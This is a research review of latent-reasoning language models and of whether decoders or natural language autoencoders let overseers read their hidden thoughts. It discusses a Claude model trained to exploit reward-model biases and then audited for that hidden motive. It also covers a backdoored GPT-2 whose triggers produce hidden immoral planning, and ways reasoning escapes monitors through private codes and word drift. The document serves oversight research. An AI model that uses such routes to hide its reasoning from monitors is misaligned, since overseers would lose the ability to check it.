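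The decoding loss also made training more stable. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of thoughts in Coconut, accuracy generally rose up to four thoughts. With five, training sometimes collapsed, and accuracy fell to 12.5%. A collapsed model's thoughts, projected onto the vocabulary, were mostly numbers, with hardly any operators. They were also nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a healthy model with five thoughts. With SIM-CoT the distance was 32.8, and accuracy held up with as many as eight thoughts. It makes sense that the loss prevents this collapse, since a decoder can't write different steps from identical vectors. But Wei and colleagues report the best result for each number of thoughts, so we can't tell how often either method fails.

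Decoders larger than the reasoning model lowered accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B with CODI reached 56.1% with a decoder of the same size, 50.4% with a 3-billion-parameter decoder and 50.0% with an 8-billion-parameter one. With no decoder, it reached 52.7%, which is higher than with either of the larger decoders. Wei and colleagues suspect that larger decoders represent information in a different format from the reasoning model's, which makes the training signal less useful.

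The published readings are easy to follow. In a problem about 120 watermelons, the thoughts decoded to 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21, which is the right answer. Plain projection of CODI's thoughts usually shows only the results, while the decoder shows full equations. But these examples were selected, and Wei and colleagues don't report how often the decoded steps are correct.

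### An outside test of SIM-CoT's decoder

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov had less success with the decoder in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026). They used SIM-CoT on Llama 3.2 1B for arithmetic and for everyday questions, such as why people do certain things. On arithmetic, the decoded text often contained numbers from the right calculation, but it was noisy and repetitive. On the everyday questions, every thought decoded to a phrase beginning with "People".

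The training data may explain the second result. Many explanations can support the same answer to an everyday question, so the gold trace is harder to predict than an equation. A vague opening is therefore a safe guess. Models can also usually answer such questions without their latent thoughts, so those thoughts may have contained little to decode.

Ferreira and colleagues then checked whether the decoded text helps an overseer. They added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and trained monitors to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. On arithmetic, a monitor given only the answer had an AUC of about 0.81. Adding the decoder's text raised it to about 0.83, and adding words from the logit lens instead raised it to about 0.89. The thoughts therefore contained evidence of the hint that the decoder's equations left out. However, Ferreira and colleagues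 had first trained the models further to rely on hints, which may have changed the thoughts that the decoder had learned to read.

### SELR: a model that decodes its own thoughts

In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) present Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning (SELR), which uses one model as both reasoner and decoder. The model first produces its latent thoughts and an answer. It then receives the thoughts again, with an instruction to write out the reasoning they encode. This second input omits the question and any image, so the model must get whatever the solution needs from the thoughts or from its general knowledge.

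Zhao and colleagues tried two decoding losses. The full-chain loss trains the model to decode the whole solution from all its thoughts, so the information can be spread over the thoughts in any way. The single-step loss trains it to decode one step from the matching thought, which ties each step to a particular thought. For each training example, the software picks one step to decode, either with equal probability or with each step twice as likely as the one before (1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 for three steps).

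For arithmetic, the best recipe had two stages. The model started with one thought per step and the single-step loss, then switched to six thoughts and the full-chain loss. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8k:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coconut | 30.8% |
| SELR in one stage, answer loss only | 34.0% |
| SELR in one stage, with the full-chain loss | 35.0% |
| SELR in two stages, without the single-step loss | 38.0% |
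| SELR in two stages, steps picked with equal chances | 37.3% |
| SELR in two stages, later steps favoured | 42.5% |
| Written steps | 64.1% |

The decoding loss added only one point here in the one-stage version, but six on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. The best version scored about the same as SIM-CoT with Coconut on this base model, and far below reasoning in written steps.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the length of the reasoning, since the written solutions took over 150 tokens. When they cut written reasoning off after six tokens, the model's accuracy fell to 10.3%. But that model had learned to write full solutions and wasn't trained to finish in six tokens, so the comparison favors SELR.

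The method did better on questions about images. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model that accepts pictures, on solutions with three parts: a summary of the question, a caption for the image and the reasoning. The model used one thought for each part in the two-stage versions. Average results on six benchmarks were:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9% | 49.9 |
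| Written solutions | 61.3% | 218.8 |
| Heima | 60.9% | 22.8 |
| SELR, answer loss only | 61.5% | 15.6 |
| SELR, full-chain loss | 63.7% | 15.7 |
| SELR, single-step loss | 63.3–63.5% | 13.3–13.5 |

Adding either decoding loss raised accuracy by about two points, enough to beat the original model while using roughly 70% fewer tokens. On one set of maths questions, the full-chain version answered in 0.81 seconds, compared with 1.64 for the original model and 7.05 with written solutions. Its accuracy fell on MMVet, a benchmark that includes long written answers. At 7 billion parameters, the accuracy gain over the original model shrank to 0.1 points.

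### Comparison with Heima's separate decoders

Heima, an earlier method, compresses each part of a solution into a special thinking token and trains a separate decoder for each token. It uses three decoders with 8 billion parameters each, so reading the thoughts takes four models, compared with one for SELR.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate how closely the decoded text matched the reference on a scale from 1 to 5:

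| Part of the solution | Heima | SELR, single-step loss |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4.1 | 4.2–4.3 |
| Caption | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Reasoning | 3.2 | 3.4 |

SELR scored higher than Heima on every part, with a much smaller decoder. Zhao and colleagues credit the shared weights, but SELR's decoding loss also trains the latent thoughts, while they describe Heima's decoders as added afterwards. Either difference could explain the result. For whole solutions, the single-step loss scored slightly higher than the full-chain loss (about 3.45 versus 3.25).

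These ratings are also modest. A score of 3 means the text shares the theme but has clear differences, which can include significant factual errors. An overseer could rely on a decoded summary to tell what the question was about, but not on a caption for the details of the picture.

### Why agreement with the answer is weak evidence

Zhao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to score, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the model's final answer. The scores averaged about 0.5 when the answer was correct and about 0.26 when it was wrong. They interpret this gap as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning.

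The same gap can appear when the decoded text is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Suppose each question has four options, and the decoded reasoning reaches the correct one half the time, whatever the model answers. When the model's answer is correct, the reasoning matches it in 50% of cases. When the model's answer is wrong, the reasoning matches it in only 17% of cases, because the reasoning must also be wrong and reach the same one of the three wrong options by chance.

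Agreement can also arise when a thought contains the final answer and the decoder works backwards from it to write the steps.

Cases where the decoded thoughts disagree with the model's answer are more informative than cases where they agree. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model is asked how long a ship takes to return at 6 miles per hour after travelling out at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 pm. The thoughts decoded to 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 ÷ 6 = 5, all correct, but the model answered 2. The decoding loss had put a good solution into the thoughts, but the answer evidently didn't follow it. Zhao and colleagues present this as unfaithful decoding and say that "self-explainable" should not be taken as a guarantee of transparency.

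The objective allows this because the answer step receives the question as well as the thoughts. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) points out that an answer can therefore look plausible even when the thoughts have lost part of the problem. Both terms of the loss can then be low even though the answer step doesn't use the thoughts, as in the pen-counting example.

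### Reading a finished model with natural language autoencoders

The decoders above learn from gold traces, which exist only for some tasks. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, need no reference text and leave the model they read unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep one copy of that model frozen as the target and train two others, called the verbaliser and the reconstructor:

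1. Run ordinary text through the target and save a hidden state h from one layer.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's input in place of a word embedding, and have it write an explanation of h.
3. Give the reconstructor only the explanation, and have it produce a vector ĥ.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make explanations with a small squared distance between h and ĥ more likely, and train the reconstructor to reduce that distance.

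The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) ÷ (average squared distance from h to the mean state)

A reconstructor scores 0 if it always guesses the mean state and 1 if it reconstructs the state perfectly. Anthropic's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. The objective doesn't require readable text, and in early runs the explanations sometimes turned to gibberish while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far during reinforcement learning.

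The main test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. An AI agent had to find this hidden motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read the explanations and in under 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools.

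There is also some causal evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the explanation of its hidden state at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the hidden state, and applied that change to the model. About half the time, the model's next line changed to fit the new plan.

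### Errors in the explanations

The explanations often contain false details. For the rhyme, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks compare claims with the input text, so they can't verify claims about what the model was thinking.

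A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the text is accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify a hidden state while describing it wrongly. Dingeto tested a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the states were known to encode. Still, the score seems to depend mainly on the gist of the text.

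The verbaliser and reconstructor can develop a private code. In Dingeto's artificial stories, all five standard training runs produced false statements that the reconstructor relied on, as if "the colour is red" had come to mean that the shop was closed. A separately trained reconstructor did not decode these statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in Anthropic's autoencoders by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so they found little sign of a code that depends on exact wording. But paraphrasing can preserve a false statement, so Dingeto's test with a separate reconstructor is stricter.

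More training doesn't reliably make the explanations more informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several autoencoders for Qwen3-8B during training. Reconstruction kept improving, but after an early peak the explanations became less likely to reveal when a book was written or which technique the model had used on a maths problem. They suggest that details useful for rebuilding the state had displaced details useful to an auditor. They reduced false claims by rewarding true ones during a short final phase, but when they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

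### When the decoder adds steps of its own

A capable decoder can write a plausible step that the latent thought doesn't encode. SIM-CoT and SELR hide the question from the decoder, which removes the easiest source of such steps. But the decoder can also do arithmetic, and during training it is given the correct earlier tokens of each step before it predicts the next one. The table gives invented figures for the step 10 × 3 = 30.

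| Next token | Decoder's probability without the thought | With the thought |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 95% |
| × | 40% | 95% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |
| = | 99% | 99% |
| 30 | 98% | 98% |

To produce the text 10 × 3 = 30, the decoder uses the thought for the first three tokens and computes the 30 itself. It would therefore produce the same text even if the reasoning model had never computed 30. A thought can also contain only 30, in which case the decoder adds a common calculation that gives 30.

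Researchers could measure this token by token by giving the decoder a thought from a different problem, the same swap that would test a codebook's decoder. The swap would also show how much of SELR's image captions is guesswork.

### When the thought carries more than the decoder reports

The decoding loss rewards a thought for containing the written step but doesn't penalize anything else the thought contains. Suppose the toy model's vectors had a fourth number, which the decoder ignores. The thoughts (2, 0, 1, 5) and (2, 0, 1, −5) would both decode as "thirty". The fourth number could still encode that the user had suggested an answer, or that the conversation looked like a test, and the answer step could use that information. A vector has room for this because it can hold far more information than the five tokens of 10 × 3 = 30.

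In the hint experiment, the logit lens found traces of the hint that were missing from the SIM-CoT decoder's output, so the decoder probably left out information that the latent thoughts contained. A larger decoder wouldn't necessarily fix this, because it would still be trained only to reproduce the gold trace, which never includes a hint.

Natural language autoencoders come with a measure of how much their text misses. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 means the text leaves 20% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained. SIM-CoT and SELR have no such measure, though a developer could add one by training a reconstructor to rebuild each thought from its decoded step.

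Training the reasoning model itself to shrink the unexplained part would be riskier. Dingeto tried a loss that pulls a model's hidden states towards their own reconstructions. The model predicted text as well as before, but newly fitted readers could no longer recover facts that had been readable in its states.

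## Do the decoded words show what the answer depends on?

The decoded words sometimes show what the answer depends on, but far from reliably. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers replace a model's latent thoughts with thoughts from a slightly altered problem, decode them, and check whether the answer changes to fit the altered problem. In the latent reasoning model with the best published results on this test, the decoded words and the answer both matched the altered problem in about 41% of cases.

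### Why decoding shows only a correlation

A decoded word can agree with the answer because both come from the question, as in the pen-counting example. Someone reading those thoughts would see the right numbers before the right answer every time, just as they would if the answer depended on the thoughts.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control version of GPT-2 Small in the same stages as Coconut, but replaced the latent thoughts with fixed learned tokens, so no thought could feed into the next. On school arithmetic, the control's states decoded into correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. On logic puzzles, the control showed the same spread of candidates that Hao and colleagues had taken as a sign of search. These patterns therefore don't require latent reasoning.

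Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts (or the learned tokens) and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Arithmetic, with → without | Logic puzzles, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% → 7.7% | 98.0% → 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% → 25.6% | 80.0% → 80.0% |
| Control with learned tokens | 26.4% → 21.4% | 95.4% → 95.6% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 30.8% → 39.1% | 96.0% → 91.8% |

On arithmetic, the control lost only 5 points while CODI lost 16, although the control's states were easier to decode. The last model was also trained on examples from other stages, and it did better on arithmetic without its thoughts. It had probably learned to write out its steps when it had no thoughts.

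Removing thoughts is a crude test, because a model may switch to another method without them. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran each model on a different question and inserted states from its run on the original question. On the logic puzzles, inserting the original thoughts did nothing to restore the original output. On arithmetic, inserting all the thoughts restored it better than inserting any other group of states, for both Coconut and CODI. They conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree and varies with the task.

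### The swap test

A stricter test checks the reading and its effect on the answer together. One version of it works like this:

1. Change one number in a question to make a twin with a different answer.
2. Run the model on the twin, save its thoughts and decode them.
3. Run the model on the original question, but replace its thoughts with the saved ones.
4. Check whether the answer fits the twin, the original question or neither.

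Suppose Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years. The solution is 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. In the twin, Ann is 8, so it is 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 19. After the swap, the model has the original question, which leads to 21, and the twin's thoughts, which lead to 19. If the thoughts decode as 16 and the model answers 19, the decoded words match the answer. If they decode as 16 but the model answers 21, it did not use them. If it answers 19 but the decoded words still show 18, the thoughts affected the answer in a way that the decoded words didn't show.

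Because the test swaps whole thoughts, a successful swap shows only that the answer depends on something in them, not that it depends on each decoded number. The twin's thoughts may contain 19 as well as 16, and the model could copy the 19 without using the 16.

The result also depends on which part of the model the researchers swap. For each position in the text, attention stores a key, which determines how much later positions attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive. *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) swaps these separately. In its example, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 5 + 8 = 13. The researchers replace the stored values with those from a problem that leaves 11 red balls, so the answer should change to 11 + 8 = 19.

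In a CODI version of GPT-2, swapping the values stored at the latent positions made the new answer the highest-scoring of a fixed set of candidates at least 99.6% of the time. Swapping only the keys, or only the current hidden state, had a much weaker effect. Values from a problem that merely had the same answer also had a much weaker effect, which suggests that the model was not just copying a final number. In models with 8 billion parameters, however, swapping what the model had stored at the latent positions never produced the new answer on several tasks, while swapping what it had stored for the question did so at least 96.9% of the time. Small models may therefore depend on their latent positions in a way that larger ones do not.

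### How FLaRe produces its thoughts

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, used the twin test on their own method, FLaRe, and on three earlier ones. FLaRe makes latent thoughts out of compressed written solutions, in three steps:

1. **Compression.** An encoder turns a written solution, in bare equations, into eight vectors of 512 numbers each. A decoder learns to write the equations back from these vectors alone. Together they form an autoencoder, and the researchers then freeze the decoder.
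2. **Generation.** A language model learns to produce such vectors from a question, starting from random noise.
3. **Answering.** The same language model receives the question and the finished vectors, and writes the answer.

The second step uses flow matching. During training, the software mixes the compressed solution with noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × solution

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the solution). The model receives the question and the mixture, and learns to predict the solution minus the noise. If the solution were (2, 0, 1) and the noise (0, 2, −1), the mixture at t = 0.5 would be (1, 1, 0) and the correct prediction (2, −2, 2). To solve a new problem, the model starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction, usually 20 of them.

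In a second training stage, the model generates eight thoughts for each of many new questions. The frozen decoder turns them into equations, and training keeps the solutions that reach the correct answer. Training also backpropagates the error in the model's own answers through every denoising step. With Llama 3.2 1B, this stage raised accuracy on GSM8k from 55.3% to 59.1%, compared with 62.5% for written reasoning.

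### Results of the twin test

Ouali and colleagues tested 824 pairs of questions. PCCoT, one of the earlier methods, learns from written solutions, as CODI does, but refines all its thoughts in parallel.

| Model | Follows the twin | Keeps the original answer | Neither | Follows the twin, if it can solve both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 97.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 99.9% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 29.5% | 63.2% | 19.2% |
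| PCCoT | 27.7% | 20.8% | 51.6% | 62.3% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 19.8% | 48.4% | 68.4% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7% | 8.7% | 51.6% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3% | 15.0% | 47.7% | 76.1% |

The first column favors written reasoning, because the researchers supplied the correct steps for the twin, while the latent models had to use their own thoughts, which were often wrong. The last column is fairer, since it counts only pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly without a swap.

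The second stage made FLaRe more accurate but less dependent on its thoughts. When the researchers replaced the model's thoughts with those from an unrelated question, the first-stage model's accuracy fell to 5.9% and the second-stage model's fell to 21.6%. With no thoughts, both versions answered about 40% of questions correctly, so part of their accuracy did not depend on the thoughts.

Ouali and colleagues then took the pairs in which the changed number affects an intermediate result, and compared the answers with the decoded thoughts:

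| Model | Decoded thoughts show the twin's values | Answer follows the twin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| PCCoT | 32.7% | 34.9% | 13.5% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |

The earlier methods, Coconut and CODI, fail in different ways. Coconut's decoded thoughts showed the twin's values fairly often, but its answers rarely followed them. CODI's answers followed the twin more often, but in about 60% of those cases the decoded words didn't show the twin's values. When FLaRe's answer followed the twin, its decoded thoughts showed the twin's values over 90% of the time. Part of this advantage comes from the decoding method, because FLaRe has a trained decoder with 3 billion parameters, while the researchers decoded the other models' thoughts by taking the top word from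 the output head.

### Why FLaRe's answers often don't match

In about 40% of pairs, FLaRe's thoughts decoded to the twin's values but the model didn't give the twin's answer. Ouali and colleagues explain that these thoughts usually contained the right intermediate value, followed by a mistake. In the example about Ann, they might decode as 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 18, after which the model answers 18. The decoded words would describe the model's reasoning correctly, including the mistake, but the test would count this as a failure because the twin's answer is 19.

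The 41% therefore does not directly measure how often the decoded words are faithful. Comparing the model's answer with the end of the decoded solution, whether that solution is right or wrong, would be a closer measure.

Another possible cause is that the decoder repairs flawed thoughts. It writes the equations one token at a time, so it can turn an imprecise thought into a well-formed solution. After the second stage, the decoded solutions were correct for 62.6% of GSM8k problems, compared with 59.1% for the model's own answers. For at least some problems, the decoder therefore produced a correct solution from a thought that led the model to a wrong answer.

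FLaRe's encoder would also allow a more precise test than the twins. Researchers could write a solution that contradicts itself, such as 8 × 2 = 16 followed by 16 + 3 = 21, compress it and give it to the model as its thoughts. An answer of 19 would show that the model computes from the 16, while 21 would suggest that it copies the last number or relies on the question.

### Better reconstruction did not bring better reasoning

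Ouali and colleagues trained 66 autoencoders, then trained a model on each. How often an autoencoder reproduced a written solution word for word hardly predicted how often the model's thoughts decoded to the right answer (correlation −0.12).

Using 32 vectors instead of eight raised exact reconstruction from 96.8% to 99.4%, but the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. The researchers attribute this drop to the model having to generate every detail that the code preserves, using only the question. Adding noise and errors while training the autoencoder lowered exact reconstruction from 99.8% to 96.8% but raised accuracy from 43.8% to 47.1%, probably because nearby vectors then decoded to the same solution, so the model didn't have to produce an exact vector.

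An overseer should therefore not judge a decoder by how well it reconstructs text from the encoder's own vectors, because the overseer needs to read the thoughts the model generates, which are less precise.

### When a model stops following the problem

Most of these tests examine finished models. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested copies saved throughout training, mainly on ProsQA logic puzzles. They changed one statement in each puzzle so that the other of its two possible answers became correct. If a puzzle asks whether Tom is a zhorpus or a lempus, changing "Every wumpus is a zhorpus" to "Every wumpus is a lempus" might do this. Their measure is

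responsiveness = share of puzzles solved both before and after the edit ÷ share solved before it

When GPT-2 Small was trained with Coconut, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6% during the second and third latent stages, while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Responsiveness was 16.6% for the best Coconut checkpoint, compared with 72.5% for a model that wrote out its steps. CODI was unresponsive from the start and reached only 3.8%.

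Editing alone did not make the models fail. A late version of the Coconut model was right 97% of the time when an edit left the correct answer unchanged, but only 21% of the time when the edit changed it. Guessing between the two options would have been right 50% of the time, so the model presumably relied on some clue that the edit left in place.

Jin and colleagues traced the loss to the point at which the reasoning becomes fully latent. For three-step puzzles, this happens in the third stage, which removes the last written step. In that stage, responsiveness fell most for three-step puzzles and less for longer ones, which still had written steps. When the researchers delayed the third stage by six passes through the training data, the drop also came six passes later.

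Editing the question doesn't directly test the thoughts, so they also swapped thoughts between the original and edited puzzles. This changed only 2 of 2,430 answers. The tests included a version of the model from just before the drop, which still followed most edits to the question. That version still wrote out its later steps, which probably let it follow the edits. The model lost this ability when the written steps disappeared.

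On arithmetic, answers depended more on the model's thoughts when they were open-ended than when the model chose between two options. Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on the same GSM8k problems in each format. Replacing the thoughts with random noise changed 64% of the open-ended answers early in training and 87% at the end. With two options, the share fell from 32% to 10%. The wrong options may have provided clues, so the format alone may not explain the difference.

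The results of replacement tests like this also depend on what researchers substitute for the thoughts. In a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B trained on ProsQA, replacing the thoughts with zeros changed 37% of answers, but replacing them with average thoughts changed only 0.4%. The zeros may simply have disrupted the model.

Jin and colleagues added a loss that trained each thought to predict, through the model's own output head, the first token of the category reached in the step that thought replaced. Final responsiveness rose from 10% to 30%, and accuracy also improved. This is some evidence that a decoding loss can make a model follow the problem more closely, although the model with written steps still did much better. They tested the loss only with GPT-2 Small on ProsQA.

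### Swapping thoughts between unrelated questions

An earlier study found that latent thoughts had even less influence on the answers of larger Coconut models. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to use either five latent thoughts or written steps. They then gave each model the reasoning it had produced for another question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

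| Model | Written steps, own → swapped | Latent thoughts, own → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

Swapping the written steps changed 53% to 75% of answers, while swapping the latent thoughts changed 8% to 23%. In another test, the researchers shifted the reasoning states so that a harmful request would look harmless to a classifier. In Llama 3 8B, shifting the written steps had the intended effect on the output in 50% of cases, but shifting the latent thoughts did so in only 5%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were much closer, at 11.9% and 9.6%.

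Zhang and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their description of latent thoughts as "uninterpretable placeholders". The models they tested had learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA logic puzzles, so there was little reason to expect their latent thoughts to help with exam questions. Aswal and colleagues found that Coconut on GPT-2 Small depends heavily on its latent thoughts when doing arithmetic.

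### The case for faithful thoughts

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* makes the case that thoughts are faithful. The paper studies Coconut and CODI in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One of its similarity measures is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖ZᵀC‖² ÷ (‖ZᵀZ‖ × ‖CᵀC‖)

Each row of Z holds the averaged thoughts for one problem, and the same row of C holds the hidden state after the matching written step, both measured relative to their averages. The double bars stand for a matrix's overall size. A score of 1 means the problems form the same pattern in both sets, apart from rotation and scale.

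The table sets this measure beside the paper's other tests:

| Test | Result | Bears on causation? |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | High similarity | No |
| Linear map from thoughts to written steps | Cosine similarity 0.61 higher than without the map | No |
| Projecting thoughts onto the vocabulary | Top-token accuracy of 38% | No |
| Removing all thoughts | 10.7% of answers change | Yes |
| Nudging an early thought towards an answer | 21.5% to 24.1% of answers change | Yes |
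| Inserting all thoughts from another problem | 2.5% of answers change | Yes |
| Inserting written steps from another problem | 95.0% of answers change | Yes |

The first three results could hold even if the answer did not depend on the thoughts, because similar questions will tend to produce similar states in both sets.

The nudges are the best causal evidence in the paper's favour. A small change to an early thought can affect the answer, and similar changes raised arithmetic accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. However, one of the nudges follows the gradient of the correct answer's probability, so it shows only that thoughts can influence the answer when researchers push them in the most effective direction. The model may not normally use the steps that people decode from its thoughts.

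The transplants suggest the opposite, since 97.5% of answers stayed the same. The paper still describes them as a successful transfer of plans, because the change favoured the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written steps. If the 48.3% is how often the probabilities moved towards that answer, random shifts would give about the same figure. Ding and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, that models of this size get most of what they need directly from the question.

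### An answer can be available before the model settles on it

Even a faithful reading may show only what the model is considering at that moment. Two studies from November 2026 found this limitation in written reasoning.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on addition. Dalton interrupted the written solutions at many points and asked for the answer. The models often answered correctly before any reasoning, usually failed after the first few steps, and recovered near the end. Dalton counts a model as committed at a given point if its answer is correct there and at every later point. Halfway through the solutions, at most 19% of the runs in any group were committed. By the end, between 40% and 84% were.

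The interruptions may have contributed to the drop, because a model interrupted just after working out one column may give that partial result as its answer. Even so, a correct answer near the start was weak evidence that the model had settled on it.

Dalton also trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to detect whether a column receives a carried 1. When applied to states from just before the reasoning began, the probes were right about 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common case. But changing the states along the direction the probes found did not make the model add as if the carry had changed. Dalton then copied in states from a problem with the opposite carry, and the model gave the predicted answer in none of 64 cases.

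Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found that a probe that appears to detect a model's final answer can instead be detecting the next word. Their task gives a model several candidate answers, which it discusses before choosing one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to identify the eventual answer was correct 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the hidden state at that point with one from just before the model named a different candidate. The model then wrote the different name in 70% of cases, but its final answer almost never changed.

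This is not a general rule. In Qwen3-8B, on exam questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, even before the model had mentioned any options. Han and colleagues changed the model, task and reader together, so they can't tell which change caused the difference.

If a latent thought decodes as 40, an overseer still has to find out whether 40 is the model's conclusion or one of several candidates. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a probe that makes this distinction in written reasoning by labelling each sentence as containing no guess, an intermediate guess or the final guess. The probe uses only recent sentences, so it can run while the model is still writing.

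### Detecting misaligned reasoning without decoding it

An overseer may not need to decode a model's reasoning into words to tell whether the model is planning harm. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tried to detect such planning directly from the vectors.

Ramjee trained GPT-2 Small with a Coconut-style method on 10,000 stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. The training built in two trigger tokens. The arming trigger went with immoral reasoning followed by a moral answer. The release trigger did nothing alone, but together with the arming trigger it led to an immoral answer.

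| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral answers in testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

The second row is the dangerous case because its answers look almost as harmless as those in the first. Ramjee trained a probe for each thought to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, where the answers differ. Ramjee then tested the probes on distinguishing prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with no trigger, where the answers are nearly the same. The probe for the first of the six thoughts was right 89.4% of the time, but accuracy fell steadily to 58.3% for the last. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning harm early and then suppressing it, and concludes that monitors should concentrate on the first thoughts.

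A simpler explanation is that the probes may have detected a trace of the arming trigger that faded with each thought. In both comparisons, only one group of prompts contains that trigger. Training the model with a second trigger that doesn't affect its reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations. If the probes also reacted to this second trigger, they would not be detecting misaligned reasoning.

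The swap test could show whether the thoughts contain the harmful plan. Researchers could take the thoughts from a prompt with only the arming trigger and insert them into a run with only the release trigger. Neither prompt normally leads to harmful answers, so if the combination did, the inserted thoughts would have to contain the plan.

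## Do the words keep their ordinary meaning under further training?

Words don't necessarily keep their ordinary meaning under further training. A developer can restrict a model to words from its vocabulary, but this doesn't fix what the model uses them for. If later training rewards only correct answers, the model can learn to use a word in any way that helps, even if that differs from its ordinary meaning. The clearest evidence comes from written reasoning, where people can see the words directly. Models rewarded only for correct answers have mixed languages, used familiar words for the wrong things and written passages that people can't follow.

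### How a word can take on a private use

Suppose a model reasons in short notes. For the problem about Ann, who is 9 and whose brother is twice her age, it writes "9 twice 18" and then adds 3. Where "twice" belongs, it writes "twice" 98% of the time and "dog" the other 2%. After "twice", it answers correctly in 60% of attempts, because it sometimes confuses this use with phrases like "twice a week". After "dog", it answers correctly in 70% of attempts. It still doubles the number because the question requires it, and "dog" has no other use in arithmetic that could interfere.

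Reinforcement learning therefore favours "dog". In a simplified version, each round multiplies the odds of "dog" against "twice" by e^(0.70 − 0.60), or about 1.105:

| Round | Probability of "dog" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 60.2% |
| 20 | 13.1% | 61.3% |
| 40 | 52.7% | 65.3% |
| 60 | 89.2% | 68.9% |
| 80 | 98.4% | 69.8% |

By round 80 the model nearly always writes "9 dog 18". Training has changed the later layers too, so "dog" may now work as an instruction to double the number before it, even if the question doesn't mention doubling.

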